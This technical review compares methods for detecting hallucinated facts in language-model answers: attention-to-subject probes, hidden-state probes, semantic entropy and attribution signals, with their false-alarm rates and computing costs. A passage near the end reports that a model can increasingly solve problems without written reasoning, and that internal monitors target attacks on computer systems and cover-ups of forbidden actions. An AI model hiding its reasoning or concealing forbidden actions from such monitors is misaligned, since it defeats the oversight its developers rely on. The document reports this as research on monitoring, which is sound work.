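A developer can read the internal values of its own model, but customers of a commercial model usually get only its text output. They could run the question and answer through a smaller open model, called a proxy, and monitor that instead. But a proxy's attention to a name depends on what it has stored. If a botanist's name was not in its training data, the proxy may attend to the name weakly even when the larger model has answered correctly.

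Probes that read a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token, can also detect hallucinations in text from other models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested each probe on text from the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's score on its own model's text. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, probably because the smaller models lacked the knowledge to recognise some true statements.

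In a conversation, the question may not name the subject, as in "And where was she born?" The monitor then has to identify who "she" refers to, and if it marks the wrong words, it measures attention to something irrelevant. Hidden-state probes and SinkProbe don't need a marked subject.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. Suppose a model typically gives the subject an attention weight of 0.15 in questions about birthplaces and 0.30 in questions about headquarters. Flagging every weight below 0.20 would then flag most answers about birthplaces, right or wrong. SAT Probe's separate coefficients for each head help only if the same heads matter for a new topic, which may not be true of larger models.

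Hidden-state probes can also do poorly on tasks they weren't trained on. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on Llama-2-7B's vector at the last token of a request, before the model had written anything. Over 15 kinds of task, it predicted with an average accuracy of 84% whether the response would be made up. They labelled responses only where three automatic measures agreed, which apparently left out the doubtful cases. A network trained on question answering was right 73% of the time on new sets of questions and 65% of the time on translation. One trained on translation was right on only 37.5% of questions, which is worse than chance.

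### Attention weights in fast code

Most serving software doesn't store attention weights. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes FlashAttention, a method that avoids storing them, as the default in current language-model software. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) lists several later programs that use the same approach.

The reason is memory. In a layer with 32 heads, the full table of weights takes up about a gigabyte for a text of 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for one of 16,000 to 32,000. FlashAttention instead works through the earlier tokens in blocks, adds each block's contribution to a running total and discards the scores. For each position it keeps one summary number:

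L = log Σₙ exp(scoreₙ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that the position can attend to. A program can later recover the weight on any single token j by recomputing just that token's score:

wⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ − L)

SAT Probe needs very few of these attention weights. For a four-token name in Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, it needs 4,096 per question, one per head for each token.

Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, wrote code that recovers attention weights after the main computation. They class looking up weights at a few known positions among the statistics that need the least computation. They did not implement SAT Probe, and their code covers only response tokens, so SAT Probe would require it to treat the last prompt token as part of the response. Adapting the code looks like a modest engineering job.

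Their measurements suggest that the added processing time and memory would be manageable. Computing the statistics for five published detectors in every head and layer of Qwen3-8B added 16% to the processing time for a text of 2,000 tokens and 1.4% for one of 35,000. Each run has a fixed overhead, so the increase for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B was about 170% on the shorter text and 6% on the longer one. In their most demanding example, their method added 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes, compared with 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes for storing the full attention weights. However, the code processes a finished response in a single pass and can't yet monitor an answer as the model writes it.

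### False alarms

Suppose that 1,000 answers include 100 errors, and a detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 20% of the correct answers. It raises 80 true alarms and 180 false ones, so only 31% of its 260 alarms are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = e × h / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the share of answers that are wrong, h is the share of errors the detector catches, and f is the share of correct answers it flags. The same detector gives very different results when the error rate changes.

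| Errors in 1,000 answers | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 700 | 560 | 60 | 90% | 37% |

A larger share of the alarms are false when the model is more accurate. A detector can therefore look good on a difficult test where most answers are wrong, but still annoy users of a model that is usually right.

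Catching 80% of errors while flagging 20% of correct answers is also better than SAT Probe's usual performance. If the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, those rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88, whereas SAT Probe's median for Llama-2-70B was about 0.78. At an AUROC of 0.78, the detector would catch about 60 of the 100 errors with the same 180 false alarms. It would disproportionately miss wrong answers about famous subjects, because these more often come with strong attention to the subject.

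The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If it starts a web search, a false alarm wastes some time and money. If it makes the model decline to answer, the user loses a correct answer, which happens with 180 of the 900 correct answers in the middle row of the table.

Obeso and colleagues tried this second use with their hidden-state probes on the SimpleQA questions. Their monitor stopped an answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. The answers that the monitor didn't stop were right more often, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical.

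### When a document supplies the answer

Many deployed systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). The model can then copy the answer from a document, so it has less need for the information about the subject stored in its weights. Low attention to the name in the question is normal in this case, and a monitor that treated it as a warning would flag good answers.

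In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B and Phi-2 on 1,209 factual prompts, with and without a short passage that GPT-4 wrote for each prompt and that contained the answer exactly once. They measured how much the subject in the question and the answer in the passage each contributed to the last position through attention.

| Model | Subject, no document | Subject, with document | Answer in the document |
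|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Phi-2 | 72.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 |

With the document present, blocking attention to the subject in the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%, while blocking attention to the answer in the document lowered it by up to 20% in Llama-2-7B and 25% in Phi-2. These averages include only the largest 5% of contributions, because most layers had almost no effect.

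Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the last position ignores the subject and relies solely on the document, which goes further than their results support. Most of the answer's probability survived either block, so information must have reached the last position in other ways. A passage about the Space Needle will usually name it too, and the last position can still attend to that mention when the name in the question is blocked. They also report that the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token fell from 0.2 to 0.0375 in a causal trace of 50 prompts. But for the lower figure they had added noise to the whole document as well as the subject, and for the higher figure only to the subject. Restoring one vector would repair less of the damage when the document was also noised, even if the model used its stored knowledge equally in both cases.

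For supplied text, a monitor needs to know whether the answer departs from the document. Lookback Lens, a detector from 2024, starts from the share of attention that each token of the answer gives to the prompt:

share on the prompt = sum of the attention weights on all the prompt's tokens

The rest of the attention goes to the answer written so far. A classifier learns how this split differs in each attention head between answers that the document supports and answers that it doesn't, without anyone having to mark the subject of the question.

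Volodichev and colleagues tested related signals by having small Qwen3 models read a document, a question and another model's finished answer. A classifier then predicted whether the document supported the answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score on three test sets with Qwen3-8B as the reader.

| Signals | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.433 | 0.665 | 0.576 |
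| Seven simple attention features | 0.550 | 0.637 | 0.527 |
| Attention sinks | 0.592 | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| Hidden states | 0.557 | 0.742 | 0.670 |
| Sinks and hidden states | 0.594 | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| Best of nine models asked to judge the answer | 0.623 | 0.755 | 0.655 |

In tests with four sizes of Qwen3, adding attention features to the other signals significantly raised the F1 score in six of the 12 combinations of model and test set, and never significantly lowered it. So attention can provide information that hidden states don't, though the gain with Qwen3-8B on TRIVIA+ was negligible.

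Some of these scores could still come from the wording of the answers. Before Volodichev and colleagues filtered HaluBench, a classifier given only the words of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.84. They did not test attention to the subject of the question as a feature.

### Graphs and tables

Supplied facts can also come as a graph or a table, which the system has to write out as text. The main experiment in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 5,000 questions about films, each with about 20 facts in lines such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The lines always included what the model needed to answer.

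Li and colleagues calculated two scores for each answer. The first is the attention weight on the lines that connect the question's subject to the right answer, minus the weight on everything else. The second is the cosine similarity between the model's hidden state at each token of its answer and the best-matching supplied fact. They split the answers at the median of each score and counted the errors in each group. They repeated this for questions that require two linked facts and for questions about tables.

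| Attention to connecting lines | Match with supplied facts | Errors, one fact | Errors, two linked facts | Errors, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

The highest error rate was always in a group with a poor match. Attention was less consistently related to errors. Among answers with a poor match, strong attention to the connecting lines was associated with fewer errors when the question needed one fact, but with many more when it needed two. Li and colleagues conclude that failures in the MLP layers track errors more reliably than attention does.

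However, the hidden state they used comes from near the end of the model and combines the outputs of all the earlier attention and MLP layers, so a poor match could begin in either type of layer. On questions with two linked facts, attention separated errors from correct answers better than the match did. The study is also correlational, and on one-fact questions neither score had a correlation with correctness stronger than 0.15.

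A classifier that combined the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the researchers used the right answer to find the connecting lines, and a deployed monitor doesn't have that answer. The monitor would need another way to choose the lines, and its accuracy could be lower.

### Rival detectors for answers from memory

When no document is supplied, the main alternatives to monitoring attention are hidden-state probes and repeated sampling. Repeated sampling generates several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, first groups answers by meaning, so that "Vimmerby" and "the town of Vimmerby" count as the same answer. It needs no access to the model's internals, but each additional answer takes more computing time.

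Obeso and colleagues compared it with probes that score each token as the model writes it. They prompted models for long, detailed answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date and citation as supported or not. The simpler of their two probes applies a formula like SAT Probe's to the hidden state in a late layer, and gives each entity the highest score among its tokens. The other also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights that can change what it writes. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B and, in brackets, the share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

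| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The probes did well even on mathematics, although their training data contained no mathematics problems. The results were less one-sided for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on short trivia answers, where the plain uncertainty of its next-token probabilities scored 0.94, slightly better than the simple probe's 0.92.

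A false-alarm rate of 10% is still high for long text, because an answer that names 30 real people, places and dates would set off three false alarms on average. The labels are also imperfect. Claude caught 81% of the errors deliberately inserted in a test, but it also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. These labeling errors limit both the training of the probes and the accuracy of their scores.

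Obeso and colleagues focused mainly on invented entities, but they note that many factual errors connect real entities in the wrong way, as in "Obama was born in Chicago."

These figures can't be compared directly with SAT Probe's because the two sets come from different models and questions. But Cheang and colleagues compared the two signals directly, and the hidden state at the last position outperformed attention weights throughout. The model already computes hidden states, and using them doesn't require marking the subject, so a developer who could use only one signal would have little reason to choose attention.

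Attribution signals measure how much a particular part of the model contributes to a token. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, set the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers to zero and recorded how much less likely each token became:

signal = log P(token) − log P(token | those MLP layers switched off)

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing layers 12 to 18 hurt factual answers most. The signal was high for names, numbers and other factual tokens and close to zero for words such as "the". Unusually high values were more common for made-up tokens than for others. MLP layers separated factual tokens from function words better than attention layers did.

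So a wrong token can depend on the MLP layers more than a right one does. We might expect this when a strong but wrong association produces the answer, as with Obama and Chicago. The signal could then catch errors that monitoring attention to the subject would miss. Ryu and colleagues did not separate these errors from others, and they say their method doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use it.

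They used the signal to steer the model's choice of words. Switching layers off for every token would roughly double the computing time, so they trained a small network to estimate the signal from a hidden state. The system then penalised candidate tokens with a very high estimate and favoured those with a moderate one. This added about 10% to the time per token.

The benefit varied widely. For biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, the factual precision score rose from 47.1 to 67.2, but for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B it rose by less than one point. On one set of short questions, the share of Llama's answers that exactly matched the expected wording fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. Ryu and colleagues attribute part of that drop to longer answers, which don't count as exact matches.

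### Long answers and written reasoning

SAT Probe measures attention only once, but a long answer contains many claims, often about people or places that the question didn't mention. A monitor would have to identify the subject of each claim and measure attention to it. The tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues and by Cheang and colleagues don't show how well this would work.

Results from hidden-state probes are some reason for caution. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on short answers and tested them on long ones, the AUROC was about 0.10 lower than for probes trained on long answers. Adding more short training examples didn't eliminate the difference. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC when tested on short ones.

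Models that reason in writing before they answer are also harder to monitor this way. Suppose the model first writes "Astrid Lindgren was born in Vimmerby" in its notes. When it answers, it can copy "Vimmerby" from those notes, much as it would from a supplied document, so its attention to the name in the question may be low even if it recalled the fact correctly. A monitor would have to measure attention when the model first writes the fact. This is a prediction from the work on supplied documents, and the studies of subject attention described so far did not test it on reasoning models.

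Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This has increased Anthropic's interest in monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but the interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

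The team is mainly concerned with unwanted behaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The example shows that a developer can run internal monitors on a deployed model, but it provides no evidence that attention to the subject is a good thing to measure.

### A check after fine-tuning

A developer could also use attention to the subject to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, without judging individual answers. The developer would put the same short questions to both versions, with the subjects already marked, and calculate

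change = average attention to the subject after − average attention before

This removes most of the practical obstacles. The developer has full access to both versions, nobody needs to locate subjects in live conversations, and the prompts are short enough for ordinary attention code to store every weight. Averaging also makes small changes detectable. If the change varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.003. The developer could then detect an average fall of 0.02, which is too small to detect from any single answer.

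A fall in attention to the subject isn't necessarily harmful, however. In one of Dang and colleagues' experiments, a training penalty reduced errors on real questions even though attention to names fell further. In Zucchet and colleagues' small transformer, recall collapsed while attention patterns hardly changed, so monitoring attention would have missed the problem.

Testing accuracy on the same questions is more direct than measuring attention, and a developer who has marked the subjects can usually supply the answers as well. Measuring attention would then mainly help diagnose a drop in accuracy. If both accuracy and attention had fallen, the developer could finish training with a small batch of known facts, which restored both in Dang and colleagues' experiments, and measure again. If only accuracy had fallen, changes in the MLP layers or in the subjects' vectors would be a more likely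 cause.

The comparison should include a third version of the model, fine-tuned on questions in the same format but only about facts it already knew. Learning a format can change attention harmlessly, and the developer could use this version to measure that change. The developer should also measure attention separately for individual heads and for obscure subjects, since an overall average could hide a drop in either.

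To set an alarm threshold for average attention to the subject, researchers would need to measure it in many fine-tuned models, some with damaged recall and some without. The existing experiments each compare only a handful of models, and the researchers chose the training data to produce a difference.
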